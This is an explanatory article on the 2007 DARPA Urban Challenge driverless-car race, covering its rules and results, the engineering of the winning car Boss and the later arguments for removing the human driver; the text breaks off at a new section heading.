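# The 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge and the idea of the car with no human driver

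## The 2007 race, its rules and its result

The DARPA Urban Challenge was a race for cars without drivers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the U.S. Department of Defense, held it on 3 November 2007 on the streets of the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Eleven robot cars set off that morning, sharing the roads with one another and with ordinary cars driven by professionals to create traffic. Six finished. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon University, General Motors and several other partners, won the first prize of $2 million.

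According to DARPA, the Urban Challenge was the first time autonomous vehicles had dealt with both human-driven and robot traffic in a town setting. Several of the engineers went on to build driverless cars for public roads. DARPA's rules did not allow anyone to sit in the car or steer it remotely. The teams competed over how to build such a car, and none could enter one that shared the driving with a person, so the race never compared the two approaches.

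### The goal behind the races

The series stems from a goal that the U.S. Congress wrote into law in 2000. Section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, committed the armed forces to fielding "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" so that a third of deep-strike aircraft would be unmanned by 2010 and a third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015.

In the same section, "unmanned" covers any "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or remotely controlled system", so a vehicle that a soldier steered by radio from a safe distance would have counted. The target applied only to "operational ground combat vehicles", which meant those the Army bought through one procurement programme, Future Combat Systems. FCW's *A race to the technological frontier* (2007) left out both points and had Congress ordering the Pentagon to make a third of its ground vehicles autonomous.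 *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2008), the winning team's own paper by Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, kept the word "unmanned" but extended the target to all military ground vehicles. DARPA moved from unmanned to autonomous vehicles without Congress requiring it.

Military robots were normally run by remote control at the time. Carafano and Gudgel (2007), in *The Pentagon's Robots*, reported that thousands of robots were in Iraq and Afghanistan and that a person had to direct every move they made. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains the agency's choice of autonomy in terms of research policy. Unmanned aircraft had advanced quickly, but ground vehicles had not, because terrain, obstacles and weather make driving harder than flying. Few groups worked on the problem, and their prototypes often crawled, while military missions called for an average of at least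 15 to 20 mph over a useful distance. A prize looked like the quickest and cheapest way to draw in new people. The report quotes Congress's goal, which included remotely controlled vehicles, in a footnote, but never discusses remote control as a way of meeting it.

Uncrewed vehicles also had political support. In May 2006, the month DARPA announced the Urban Challenge, *Senators love robots* (2006) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed making the Pentagon certify, before it developed any new crewed system, that an unmanned one could not do the job. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has noted that the military nevertheless missed the goal for 2015.

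DARPA held the first race, the Grand Challenge, on 13 March 2004, over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, with $1 million for the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles qualified and two withdrew before the start. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it veered off a mountain switchback and stuck on a bank of earth. Four others failed in or just outside the starting area. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. Five of 23 finalists completed the 132-mile desert route, four within the time limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes (DARPA, 2014). Neither race involved traffic, and the robots had to follow a line of coordinates across rough ground without hitting anything.

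### The rules of 2007

For the third race, DARPA (2006) changed the task to simulated military supply missions in a mock town. Vehicles would have to cover 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic law, merging into moving traffic, getting round traffic circles, taking their turn at busy junctions and avoiding obstacles. Teams could apply for up to $1 million in development money or enter at their own expense. According to New Atlas, DARPA's legal authority to pay cash prizes lapsed, and the agency planned to hand out trophies until an under secretary of defence approved the cash. The second and third prizes were ultimately $1 million and $500,000, twice what DARPA had first announced.

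The cars had to follow California traffic law. About 150 DARPA officials judged them using the state's 2007 driver handbook, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). DARPA's evaluation criteria, which the blog Nuit Blanche listed in May 2007, resembled those of a driving test and included staying in lane, halting at the stop line, keeping a minimum following distance, queueing, and going in the right order at a junction. The list also included "excess delay", so a team could not satisfy the criteria simply by having its car wait.

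Teams received the course as two computer files. The route network file was a digital map of the lanes, stop lines and parking spots. DARPA gave every team the same map on 1 November, two days before the race, although the rules required only 24 hours' notice. The mission file listed the checkpoints a car had to visit, in order, and each team got it five minutes before its car left the start.

Those five minutes limited the human planning that the desert races had allowed. In 2005 DARPA had revealed the route two hours before the start (DARPA 2006). Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* describes how staff at Carnegie Mellon used that time to go over the whole route and mark the stretches to take slowly, with at least four people checking every part. The team leader, William "Red" Whittaker, then ordered finishing times of 6.3 hours for one vehicle and 7.0 for the other,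 and the software adjusted the speeds to match. Nobody drove the vehicles, but people had decided in advance how fast they should go on each stretch. With only five minutes and a network of streets to choose from, teams could hardly prepare in this way, although they could still study and correct the map.

DARPA's definition of an autonomous ground vehicle ruled out both a person at the wheel and anyone steering from a distance, so the vehicle had to find its own way as well as drive itself. The vehicle had to get all the information it needed about its surroundings from its own sensors and positioning systems.

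The ban on people was older than the Urban Challenge. In February 2003 DARPA posted draft rules for the first desert race that required vehicles with "no humans or other biological entities onboard" and forbade anyone to drive them remotely. All computing had to be done in the vehicle, and a team that used the emergency stop to save its robot from a mistake could no longer win the prize. The draft described a race of about 250 miles from Los Angeles to Las Vegas, in which vehicles did not have to obey traffic signs. By 2007 DARPA had moved the race from the desert to a town and made obeying traffic law central to the test, but it kept the ban on people unchanged.

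Nobody revisited the idea of a car with no human driver, understandably, because the purpose was to send supply trucks down mined roads without anyone in them. A commuter's car has someone in it anyway, but the military had no reason to ask whether that person should do some of the driving.

### The control loop and the levels of driving automation

A control loop is the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that controls a car. A driver sees the gap to the car in front shrink, decides to slow down, presses the brake and looks again. In a robot car, sensors, software and motors run the same cycle many times a second. A person is "in the loop" if the cycle depends on them. At Victorville, nobody was in the loop while the cars were running normally, though a crew in a chase vehicle behind each robot could pause or disable it by radio.

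The second is the scale of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published in 2014. It runs from 0 to 5 and is best read as a list of what the human still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; at most warnings or a moment's emergency braking | All the driving |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The rest of the driving, and watching the road |
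| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watching the road constantly, ready to correct the system at any time |
| 3 | All the driving, in certain conditions | Taking over when the system asks |
| 4 | All the driving in certain conditions, including bringing the car to a safe stop | Nothing, while the car stays within those conditions |
| 5 | All the driving, anywhere a person could drive | Nothing |

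The "certain conditions" are the system's operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for. A takeover is the moment when a person must resume driving. Level 2 is supervised automation, where the system does the physical work and the person in the driver's seat remains responsible for the result. From level 4 upwards, the car is fully driverless because nobody aboard has to watch or take over.

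The level numbers classify systems by how the driving is divided between person and machine, not by how well the machine drives, so a level 4 car can still drive badly. The numbers can mislead because they look like stages that every car must pass through in order.

The SAE scale of driving automation did not exist in 2007, but DARPA's rules in effect required level 4 in a very small operating domain, a single closed air base in daylight. A car at levels 1 to 3 could not qualify, however well it drove, because those levels need a person in the driver's seat.

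### Qualifying

Eighty-nine teams applied. DARPA selected 53 and sent officials to watch their cars drive. *Caroline* (Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues, 2014) gives one team's account of the visit. The team, from Braunschweig, Germany, had to borrow a test site in San Antonio, Texas, and demonstrated its Volkswagen's lane keeping, passing and junction handling on the day of a huge thunderstorm. DARPA then cut the field to 35 teams (36 by the winning team's count), which came to Victorville in late October for eight days of tests on three courses.

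Course A tested merging. Human drivers circled a tight loop in both directions. The robot had to turn left across the traffic to join the loop, follow it, turn left out of it and repeat, completing as many laps as it could in the time allowed. It had to judge the gaps between moving cars and enter one without hesitating. Urmson and colleagues thought this was the hardest course for many of the vehicles. The human drivers honked to report aggressive robots. The robots hit one traffic car in eight days.

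Course B was a winding 2.8-mile road with no moving traffic. The robot had to keep to its lane and steer past parked cars and other obstacles, with the least room in a section that DARPA's staff nicknamed "The Gauntlet". It also had to find its assigned parking spot, pull in between two parked cars and back out.

On course C the robot had to handle a series of four-way stops. At an American four-way stop every driver halts and whoever arrived first goes first, so the software had to detect which cars were already waiting and work out when its turn came. DARPA's drivers arranged their cars differently at each junction. In the second half officials blocked the road, and the robot had to recognise the obstruction, make a U-turn and plan another route.

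DARPA had places for 20 finalists but filled only 11, mainly for safety, because there would be people in the traffic cars and officials standing around the course. DARPA had already removed the robots it trusted least before the final, so it is better to compare the six finishers with the original 89 teams than with the 11 finalists.

### The race

The cars set off about five minutes apart after sunrise on 3 November 2007, in front of a crowd of thousands. Each had to complete three missions. Boss had earned first place in the queue but started ninth because its satellite positioning failed at the start line. The team traced the fault to interference, most likely from a giant television screen nearby, which DARPA then switched off.

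| Car | Team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | Tartan Racing (Carnegie Mellon, General Motors and others) | First, 4:10:20 |
| Junior | Stanford | Second, 4:29:28 |
| Odin | Victor Tango (Virginia Tech) | Third, 4:36:38 |
| Talos | MIT | Fourth, about six hours |
| Little Ben | Ben Franklin Racing (University of Pennsylvania and Lehigh) | Finished, over the six-hour limit |
| Skynet | Cornell | Finished, over the six-hour limit |
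| Caroline | CarOLO (Braunschweig) | Out after an encounter with another robot |
| Knight Rider | University of Central Florida | Out after leaving the road |
| TerraMax | Oshkosh | Out after nearly hitting a building |
| XAV-250 | Intelligent Vehicle Systems | Out after freezing at a junction |
| AnnieWAY | Karlsruhe | Out after freezing at a traffic circle |

All five eliminations came within the first three hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared*, published two days after the race. AnnieWAY and the Intelligent Vehicle Systems truck were eliminated because they stopped where they should have kept going and did not start again in time. TerraMax, a 12-ton military truck, went astray in a parking lot, and officials halted it moments before it entered the base's old commissary. Knight Rider pulled off the road into a carport.

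Caroline's exit, in the morning, is the least clear of the five. Later summaries attribute it to a head-on collision with another robot, but DARPA called a low-speed bump between the MIT and Cornell cars early that afternoon the first true accident of the day. Urmson and colleagues also counted only one collision between vehicles in the whole race.

Of the six finishers, three completed the course without human intervention and three with minor help. DARPA ranked them on both time and infractions, so that a car that rolled through stop signs could not win on speed alone. Officials worked through the night reviewing each car's infractions. The agency never published the adjusted scores, but the penalties evidently did not change the order of the top three, since the prizewinners placed in the order of their times.

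DARPA has published conflicting accounts of which car crossed the finish line first. Its older page lists Junior arriving at 1:43 p.m. and Boss a minute later, while its current page lists Boss arriving at 1:43 and Junior nineteen minutes later. The older version is almost certainly right, because MIT Technology Review also reported that Junior finished first, and Junior had started seven places, or roughly 35 minutes, ahead of Boss. The two cars' official times differed by nineteen minutes, and someone at DARPA probably mistook that difference for the gap at the finish.

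Sources also differ on the number of traffic cars. DARPA's older page lists thirty, all Ford Tauruses with safety cages, and a little over 50 vehicles on the course in all, including the robots. Urmson and colleagues report about 50 human-driven cars. Thirty is the better figure for the traffic because DARPA owned the fleet and its figures are consistent when the total counts the chase vehicles.

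The distance is less certain, and the record supports only a range of 53 to 60 miles. DARPA had announced 60 miles, and the press repeated it. Urmson and colleagues give 85 km, or about 53 miles, and other summaries say 55. But the average speed in the same paper, 22.5 km/h over a little more than four hours, implies about 94 km, or close to 60 miles. Boss made two needless U-turns that added around two miles, which explains some of the excess.

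Tony Tether, DARPA's director, said after the awards that the races had done an important job by dispelling the notion that a car could not drive itself through city traffic and obey the rules of the road. Whittaker, whose team had just won, wanted a harder race, through the Rockies in snow, rain and fog. MIT Technology Review found a consensus among those present that the technology would reach farming, mining and space vehicles within a few years, but that fully autonomous cars for consumers were probably at least a decade away.

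## How the winning car was built to manage without people

Boss was a 2007 Chevrolet Tahoe that a person could still drive. Its builders added electric motors to turn the steering column, press the brake and shift gears, but they kept the wheel, the pedals and four seats, and pressing one button returned the car to manual control. In testing, a safety driver could take over if the system made a mistake. On race day there was no safety driver, so the software had to get the car out of any trouble by itself.

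*Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), a shorter account than the team's 2008 paper, divides the software into four parts. Perception built a model of the surroundings, mission planning chose the route, the "behavioral executive" applied the rules of the road, and motion planning worked out the path the car would follow. Together they ran as 60 processes on ten computers.

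### From sensors to steering

Boss carried 17 sensors, most of them radars or laser rangefinders (lidars). The main lidar, on the roof, scanned all round the car to about 70 metres. Other lidars covered the space close to the bumpers, and radars picked up moving vehicles further away. A pod above each front door held one lidar and one radar, which the software could point down a side road before the car pulled out. The team made little use of cameras. Images hold more information but are harder to interpret, and the engineers thought direct measurements of distance and speed mattered more in this race.

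Two more lasers pointed down at the road to find the painted lane markings. Satellite positioning with correction signals could place the car to within about 10 centimetres, but a little foliage overhead could interrupt the corrections, which then took around half an hour to return. Boss therefore compared the painted lines with the lanes on its map and adjusted its position estimate to match. In one test, Urmson and colleagues covered the satellite antennas with aluminium caps. The car kept to its lane for more than 5.7 km, although the uncorrected estimate drifted by up to 2.5 metres, enough to put the car in another lane or off the road.

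The software combined all this into a model of the road network, the fixed obstacles, the other vehicles, and Boss's own position and speed. It stored fixed obstacles as filled cells in a grid. It represented each moving vehicle as a series of rectangles showing where it would probably be over the next few seconds, and assumed that a vehicle on a road would follow its lane.

Boss used an object's recent movement to tell traffic from fixed obstacles. Current speed was not enough, because a car waiting at a stop line is part of the traffic, while a parked car usually is not. An object that had moved for about 0.4 seconds counted as traffic until it had stood still for roughly ten seconds. Boss could not recognise a car by its appearance, so it waited just as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car, which the team conceded looked unreasonable.

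The mission planner turned DARPA's route network file into a graph and weighted each link by expected time, distance and difficulty. It then calculated the best route to the next checkpoint from every point on the map, so if the car missed a turn, it already had the best route from its new position.

Closed roads needed more thought, since nobody could tell Boss when one had reopened. When the car found a blockage, the planner added a penalty to the cost of driving through it, and the penalty shrank with time:

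c = p × 2^(−a/h)

Here *p* is the starting penalty, *a* is the time since the car last observed the blockage, and *h* is the half-life. After one half-life the penalty is half its original size, and after three it is an eighth. Eventually the penalty is small enough that the planner selects the blocked route again, and the car goes back to check. The formula is a crude substitute for a driver's guess about how long a road will stay closed. The team acknowledged that Boss could waste time returning repeatedly to a road that nobody ever cleared.

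The behavioural executive was a set of state machines. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states, such as waiting at a stop line, with rules for moving between them. Boss had separate state machines for driving in a lane, handling an intersection and manoeuvring in an open area such as a parking lot. They contained the traffic rules, including the rule of thumb that a car should leave one vehicle length for every 10 mph of speed, and specified when Boss could break them.

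The executive used arithmetic to decide when to merge, where a human driver would use judgement. To cross a lane of moving traffic, Boss added up the time it needed to get across, the delay in its own system and a safety margin of about a second. It then divided the nearest oncoming car's distance by its speed to estimate when that car would arrive. For example, a car 60 metres away at 10 metres per second would leave six seconds. The software raised its estimate of the other car's speed slightly to allow for measurement error. Boss pulled out only after the gap in every lane it had to cross had been long enough continuously for one second.

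The motion planner then drew a line down the centre of the lane and picked several points a fixed distance ahead, some on the line and others to either side. For each point, it calculated one gentle trajectory and one that began with a sharper turn. It scored each trajectory on its smoothness and its distance from obstacles and the centre line, and the car followed the best one.

This method was fast and gave a smooth ride, but it could not find a path when something blocked the lane or a bend was too tight. For parking lots, Boss had a second planner, which searched through combinations of position, heading and speed and could include reversing. It needed more computing power and worked only below 15 mph, but it could find paths through much more awkward spaces, so the team also used it whenever the car was in trouble.

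### Taking turns at a four-way stop

At a four-way stop, Boss had to work out which car had arrived first. Its tracking was too unreliable to record when each car stopped. Vehicles disappeared from the data and reappeared, and a single car sometimes showed up as several objects.

Urmson and colleagues assigned each place in the queue at an intersection to a stop line instead of a car. Around every stop line, the software drew a polygon that reached three metres back along the lane, with a metre of margin on all sides. It recorded the time when a vehicle's front bumper entered the polygon. The software applied the same test to Boss, so Boss gained no advantage from knowing its own position more precisely than other cars' positions. If a vehicle briefly disappeared from the data, the polygon stayed occupied and the vehicle kept its turn. To make Boss yield to the right when two cars arrived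 together, the software treated cars on the right as arriving about half a second earlier and cars on the left as arriving about half a second later. Boss went when its stop line had the earliest time and the intersection was clear.

Sometimes nobody moves at a four-way stop. Human drivers resolve this by waving or edging forward, but Boss could not read a wave. If no other vehicle had moved after ten seconds, the software gave Boss the turn, on the assumption that the others would not take theirs. Boss then crossed at no more than 5 mph. It had no procedure for calling off the attempt once it had started, and if another robot set off at the same moment, it relied on the motion planner to avoid a collision, a risk that the low speed made tolerable.

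### Error recovery

The team expected Boss to fail in ways nobody had foreseen, because some bugs would survive testing and other robots might break the rules. The error-recovery software was meant to make sure that Boss, as Urmson and colleagues put it in 2009, "never gives up". When the normal plan failed, the software picked a new manoeuvre, allowing more risk after each failure.

The winning car's designers wanted its recovery software to produce a sequence of different manoeuvres, since repeating a failed one is rarely useful, and to suit them to the kind of place the car was in. They also wanted the software to be simple, because complicated recovery software would add its own bugs. Caltech had already run into this problem. According to Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2008), in *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, Caltech's car failed in the 2005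 desert race mainly because its fault-handling module could not respond properly to certain combinations of faults. The module was so complex that the team had struggled to verify it.

Boss's recovery system used a single number, the recovery level, which was zero in normal driving. When a manoeuvre failed, the level rose and the software chose a new goal, which was a position for the car to reach and a direction to face. At higher levels, the goals were further away or broke more road rules. A manoeuvre counted as a failure immediately if the motion planner reported that it could find no path. Otherwise, it counted as a failure if the car had not advanced 10 metres towards its goal in 90 seconds, the limit used on race day.

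When Boss reached a recovery goal, the software reset the level to zero and normal driving resumed. The software also stored the old level, and if the same problem returned immediately, it set the level one higher than the stored value. Without this rule, Boss could have kept backing away from an obstacle and driving up to it again indefinitely.

Suppose Boss is on a two-way street and a row of barrels blocks its lane. The normal planner fails, and the sequence below begins. The distances are those the team used on race day.

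| Recovery level | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | A point 20 metres ahead in the same lane |
| 2 | 30 metres ahead |
| 3 | About 40 metres ahead, the limit of the car's detailed sensing |
| 4 | 10 metres behind |
| 5 to 7 | The three forward goals again, each shifted by less than 5 metres |
| 8 | A U-turn |

The first goal is 20 metres away because that gave the car enough room to get round a stopped vehicle. At levels 1 to 3, the parking-lot planner looks for any safe path to the goal. If the barrels leave no gap, each attempt fails. At level 4 the car backs up, which may give it a better view of the obstacle. Backing up succeeds, so the level drops to zero and Boss tries to drive normally. The barrels are still there, so the attempt fails and the level jumps to 5. When the second set of forward goals has also failed, the software marks the road as blocked, orders a U-turn and leaves the mission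 planner to find another route.

A one-way street has no opposite lane to turn into, so the software keeps setting forward goals past 40 metres, without limit, and drops the requirement to stay near the lane. This gives the planner "complete freedom to wander the world arbitrarily", in the words of the 2008 paper.

The recovery system chose all these goals without using data about nearby obstacles, because a plan could fail when that data was wrong, and goals based on the same data would have repeated the mistake. The motion planner still checked for collisions. If a goal lay inside a wall, the planner rejected it, and the recovery system raised the level by one and tried the next goal.

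Boss had separate recovery sequences for intersections and parking lots. In an intersection, it first tried again to reach its original exit, this time using the whole intersection to manoeuvre. If that failed, it tried other exits, then places beyond the intersection and off the road. In a parking lot, it tried a triangular pattern of positions around the original goal. DARPA had promised that the assigned parking spot would be free, so Boss's designers assumed that any obstacle there was either a sensor error or about to leave. When the spot appeared full, the software therefore repeated the pattern indefinitely at slightly different angles.

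A separate program took over when the rest of the software could not get the car moving. It checked only whether the car had moved at least one metre in the past five minutes. If not, it overrode every other instruction with a small random movement, more often forwards than backwards, and then restarted the decision-making as if the car had just been switched on. The movement might free a wheel or change the view enough to remove a false obstacle. The program did not need to identify why the car was stuck, which the rest of the software had by then failed to do.

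None of this could help with broken hardware. During an endurance test before the race, a 2-millimetre gash in a signal wire cut all the car's standard electrical power. The team thought it might never have found the fault without such long tests, and Boss would then have failed in the final.

### How it worked on the day

Boss went into error recovery 17 times during the race. The first level of recovery resolved 14 of these, usually so smoothly that a spectator would not have noticed. The other three took up more than half of the 11 minutes the car spent in recovery.

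Those three came mostly from bugs and sensor errors in Boss itself. They included the two U-turns that Boss made because of a blockage that did not exist. In the case that Urmson and colleagues describe, Boss had correctly queued behind another vehicle at a stop line but stayed there after the vehicle drove off. To save time, the parking-lot planner checked whether a goal was occupied before it searched for a path, but a bug stopped it from updating the positions of moving vehicles before that check. Each new attempt failed because the planner still registered a car that had already left. The recovery system worked through its goals, declared the lane blocked and turned Boss round, which added 2.7 km to its drive.

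Anyone sitting in the car would have seen at a glance that the road was clear, but Boss needed its recovery system to leave the stop line. Although the system worked, the episode shows a limit of choosing goals without obstacle data. The planner still used that data when trying to reach the goals, so one error could defeat a whole series of attempts.

Boss also needed some luck. While it was passing an oncoming robot, its sensors measured the wrong angle for the chase vehicle behind that robot, and the software classified the vehicle as entering Boss's lane. Just as Boss swerved towards a concrete barrier, DARPA paused the whole course because of an incident elsewhere, and the car stopped in mid-swerve. When the race resumed, Boss was too close to the barrier for the planner to find a safe path. It turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute, until its estimate of its own position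 happened to shift sideways by two centimetres, which was enough for the planner to find a way out.

In qualifying, a pause had the opposite effect. A bug had placed a recovery goal about 30 metres behind Boss, and the car was reversing towards it when DARPA's officials paused the car. The pause wiped the stored recovery state, and after the restart the software put the next goal in the right place. Neither pause was meant to help or hinder the driverless car, but both changed how a recovery turned out.

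Junior, Stanford's second-placed car, used a similar approach. According to *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008), it had a state machine with 13 states and a "stuckness detector", which responded when the car had waited too long or kept returning to the same place. Junior could then cross the centre line, turn round or head for any point more than 20 metres away, and as a last resort it ignored traffic rules. It could also skip a checkpoint that it kept failing to reach. *Odin*, the paper on Virginia Tech's third-placed car, likewise describes software that analysed the situation and then selected a suitable behaviour. Junior hardly ever used its exceptional states in the race, however, because DARPA kept pausing robots when traffic jammed. In one such jam, according to an eyewitness account in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, Little Ben drove between stopped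 robots and chase cars before race control paused every vehicle on the course. Junior spent about 26 minutes paused because other robots were in difficulty. Its builders wrote that they did not know whether their car, or any other in the race, would have acted sensibly in a lasting traffic jam. The race is therefore better evidence of how these systems handled their own errors than of how they would have coped with one another.

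### What the design took for granted

Boss's designers assumed that the car must always have a next move, so its recovery sequence never ended with the car parked at the roadside, waiting for help. This suited a supply truck on a road where nobody could reach it, but it meant that the car kept taking greater risks even when its software had not correctly identified the problem. A level 4 car, by contrast, must be able to bring itself to a safe stop.

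They also treated getting stuck as a failure, because "excess delay" was among the judging criteria that Nuit Blanche listed. The team set Boss's timers to the points at which it considered further waiting worse than extra risk: ten seconds at an intersection with no activity, 90 seconds without progress and five minutes without movement.

Boss got much of its information about the roads from the map. Its engineers traced the road shapes by hand from aerial photographs. They had also written software to estimate the shape of an unmapped road from sensor data, but they left it off in the race because the map was good enough. At Stanford, according to Montemerlo and colleagues, someone spent three hours correcting DARPA's map and added about 400 points to the original 629. People had done some of the work in advance, as they had in the desert races, and their mistakes could affect how the car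 drove. For the merging course in qualifying, Boss's team had drawn the inner lanes wrongly, so the software predicted that other cars were about to swing into Boss's path. Boss stopped for about 20 seconds and then drove over the centre line for a while.

The software was designed for traffic in which other vehicles mostly keep to their lanes and take turns in order of arrival. Collision avoidance and error recovery were meant to handle the exceptions. The team noticed that human drivers quickly formed ideas, perhaps wrong ones, about what Boss was going to do. It suggested that robots might not need to learn the subtler signals drivers give each other if people could get used to driving near them.

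Finally, no one aboard needed to understand the car. When Boss sat still turning its wheels, its engineers later learned why by replaying the recorded data. A passenger would have had no good way to tell a sensible pause from a software fault, or to judge whether to step in.

In 2009, Urmson and colleagues on the winning team listed the interaction between an autonomous vehicle and its driver among the remaining challenges. They wrote that "this problem was irrelevant" in the Urban Challenge because DARPA had not allowed drivers. Once such vehicles were in use, however, they expected that "the sharing of control between driver and vehicle will be critically important", and they added that researchers were only beginning to understand how to approach it.

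In the 2008 paper, Urmson and colleagues also argued for a more limited human role, "sliding autonomy", in which a car drives itself but can request help from a human controller. They did not specify whether that person would be in the car or somewhere else. Much of Boss's complexity came from its recovery software, a good deal of which would have been unnecessary if the car could ask for help. They estimated that Boss might have asked three times in the four-hour race and saved about 15 minutes. That figure is plausible, since the three long recoveries together took at least five and a half minutes, and the two miles of needless driving would have taken another eight or nine at Boss's average speed. The team's one condition was that the car must not need help so often that the benefits of autonomy disappeared.

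## The case for taking the driver out

Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project. Chris Urmson, the first author of both papers on Boss, moved to Google in 2009, and by 2014 he was in charge of building a car without a steering wheel. The project became the company Waymo in 2016, and its cars now carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

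Urmson, Thrun and Waymo's present managers have defended removing the driver with four arguments, which differ a good deal in strength. They argue that people cause most crashes, that a person who rarely drives will not be ready to take over when needed, that supervised automation does nothing for those who cannot drive, and that a shared fleet needs cars that can travel empty.

### From the race to Google

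Google made the project public in October 2010. In its announcement, copied on the blog Metasurfing (2010), the company named three engineers from the DARPA races: Urmson; Mike Montemerlo, Stanford's software lead in 2005; and Anthony Levandowski, who had built a self-driving motorcycle. Thrun ran the team. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) counted about 15 members, eight of them with past or present ties to Carnegie Mellon. Dmitri Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive, had worked on Stanford's 2007 entry as a postdoctoral researcher. He recalled in an interview that about a dozen people began the work in 2009, several of them from the races (George and Dolgov, *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver*, 2024).

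They brought with them dense lidar and detailed maps, which Urmson (2015), in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, identified as the key technical advances of the Urban Challenge. The lidars in the first desert race scanned a single plane, so a vehicle built up its picture of the ground line by line as it moved. In 2007 several teams could use a new spinning unit from Velodyne. Its 64 lasers took more than a million distance measurements a second, enough to model the surroundings precisely in real time. In 2014 a reporter for The Atlantic Cities rode in a Google car with 64 lasers spinning on its roof.

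A good map lets the software predict where other cars will go and choose which way to look at a junction, leaving more computing power for things a map can't show. DARPA supplied the map in 2007, but Google sent out human-driven cars to record its own, according to komo-kid's *What we're driving at* (2010), another copy of the announcement.

The cameras and software changed more. Boss's engineers had made little use of cameras, but Google added one, with new software, to detect traffic signals and pedestrians. Dolgov thinks the AI of 2007 has "nothing in common" with today's.

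The team first set out to drive 100,000 miles on public roads and to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California. It met both goals in 18 months, with safety drivers aboard. It then worked on freeways for a couple of years before turning to city streets.

In May 2014 Google announced a small two-seat car of its own design. Its *Just press go* describes a vehicle with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, only buttons to start and stop and a screen showing the route. Google capped the car's speed at 25 mph and planned to build about a hundred. The early ones, however, would have manual controls so that safety drivers could test them. Popular Science's *A World Without Steering Wheels is Google's Best Idea Yet* called the car in the publicity video "something of a stunt". A few prototypes began driving on public roads in the summer of 2015, as Urmson (2015) announced in *Green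 lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*.

### Human error

In its first safety claim, in 2010, Google wrote that more than 1.2 million people died on the roads each year and that its technology might cut that number "perhaps by as much as half", a passage that Fortune's *Would you let Google drive you to work* (2010) quoted. The claim had grown by 2015, when Urmson, in Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), attributed 94 percent of the world's fatal traffic accidents to human error and argued that solving this would prevent most road deaths and injuries.

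The number comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the U.S. road safety regulator. Its investigators gathered information at crash scenes between 2005 and 2007, and the fact sheet covers a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles. They recorded one "critical reason" for each crash and assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of cases. Google had applied a finding about American crashes of all kinds to deaths worldwide.

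Similar figures had circulated for decades. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, traces a figure of 92.6 percent to a 1979 American study. Stanford CIS (2013) lists figures of 95 percent from a 1980 British study and 99 percent from a 2001 American one. It also discusses the 93 percent figure that NHTSA officials used to quote, which does not appear in the survey report they were probably citing. The agreement between these studies is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who examines a crash for a driver's mistake will nearly always find one.

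NHTSA defined the critical reason as the last failure in the chain of events before the crash, and added that it was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Solution* (2020) complained that safety organisations and transport officials repeated the number without the warning. Suppose a driver misjudges a turn at a junction with a hidden sign and no street lights. NHTSA would assign the critical reason to the driver because the misjudgement came last, even though a better sign might also have prevented the crash.

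The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, raised the more damaging objection that even when the driver really was at fault, a machine might have made the same mistake. Its researchers classified the driver errors in more than 5,000 crashes. As AASHTO Journal's *Study: Autonomous Programming Key to Crash Reduction* reports, sensing and perceiving errors alone accounted for 24 percent of crashes, and incapacitated drivers, such as those who were drunk or asleep, for another 10 percent. Driverless cars with better sensors could prevent those crashes if nothing malfunctioned. The remaining two-thirds involved errors such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging what someone else would do. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) concluded that driverless cars might prevent only about a third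 of crashes if they drove too much like people.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, replied that the study wrongly assumed driverless cars would prevent only crashes caused by perception errors or incapacity. By the institute's own calculations, it said, the cars could avoid 72 percent of crashes once those caused by speeding and other traffic violations were included (reported in Fudzilla's *Self-driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*). The reply is reasonable, and IIHS hardly disputes it, since the institute itself advised programming the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. But the higher figure is more plausible for a taxi fleet, whose operator sets the speed, than for a privately owned car whose buyer is in a hurry. Both estimates also leave out any new kinds of crash that driverless cars might cause.

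Thrun has another reason to expect machines to win in the long run. According to Bessemer Venture Partners' *Seven lessons for every robotics founder from the 'godfather of self-driving cars'* (2026), he said that a human driver learns only from their own mistakes, whereas every car in a fleet, including those not yet built, can learn from one car's mistake. That is a reason to expect a fleet to improve, but judging how well it drives at any given moment requires other evidence. The crash records of driverless cars are much better evidence for this than the 94 percent, and Waymo (2026) estimates from its own records that at least 841 people escaped injury over 270 million miles.

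Even if human error did cause nearly every crash, that alone would not justify removing the driver, because automatic braking also corrects a driver's lapses while leaving the driver in place. To justify a car with no driver, Google's engineers needed some reason to distrust the combination of person and machine.

### A driver who is not ready

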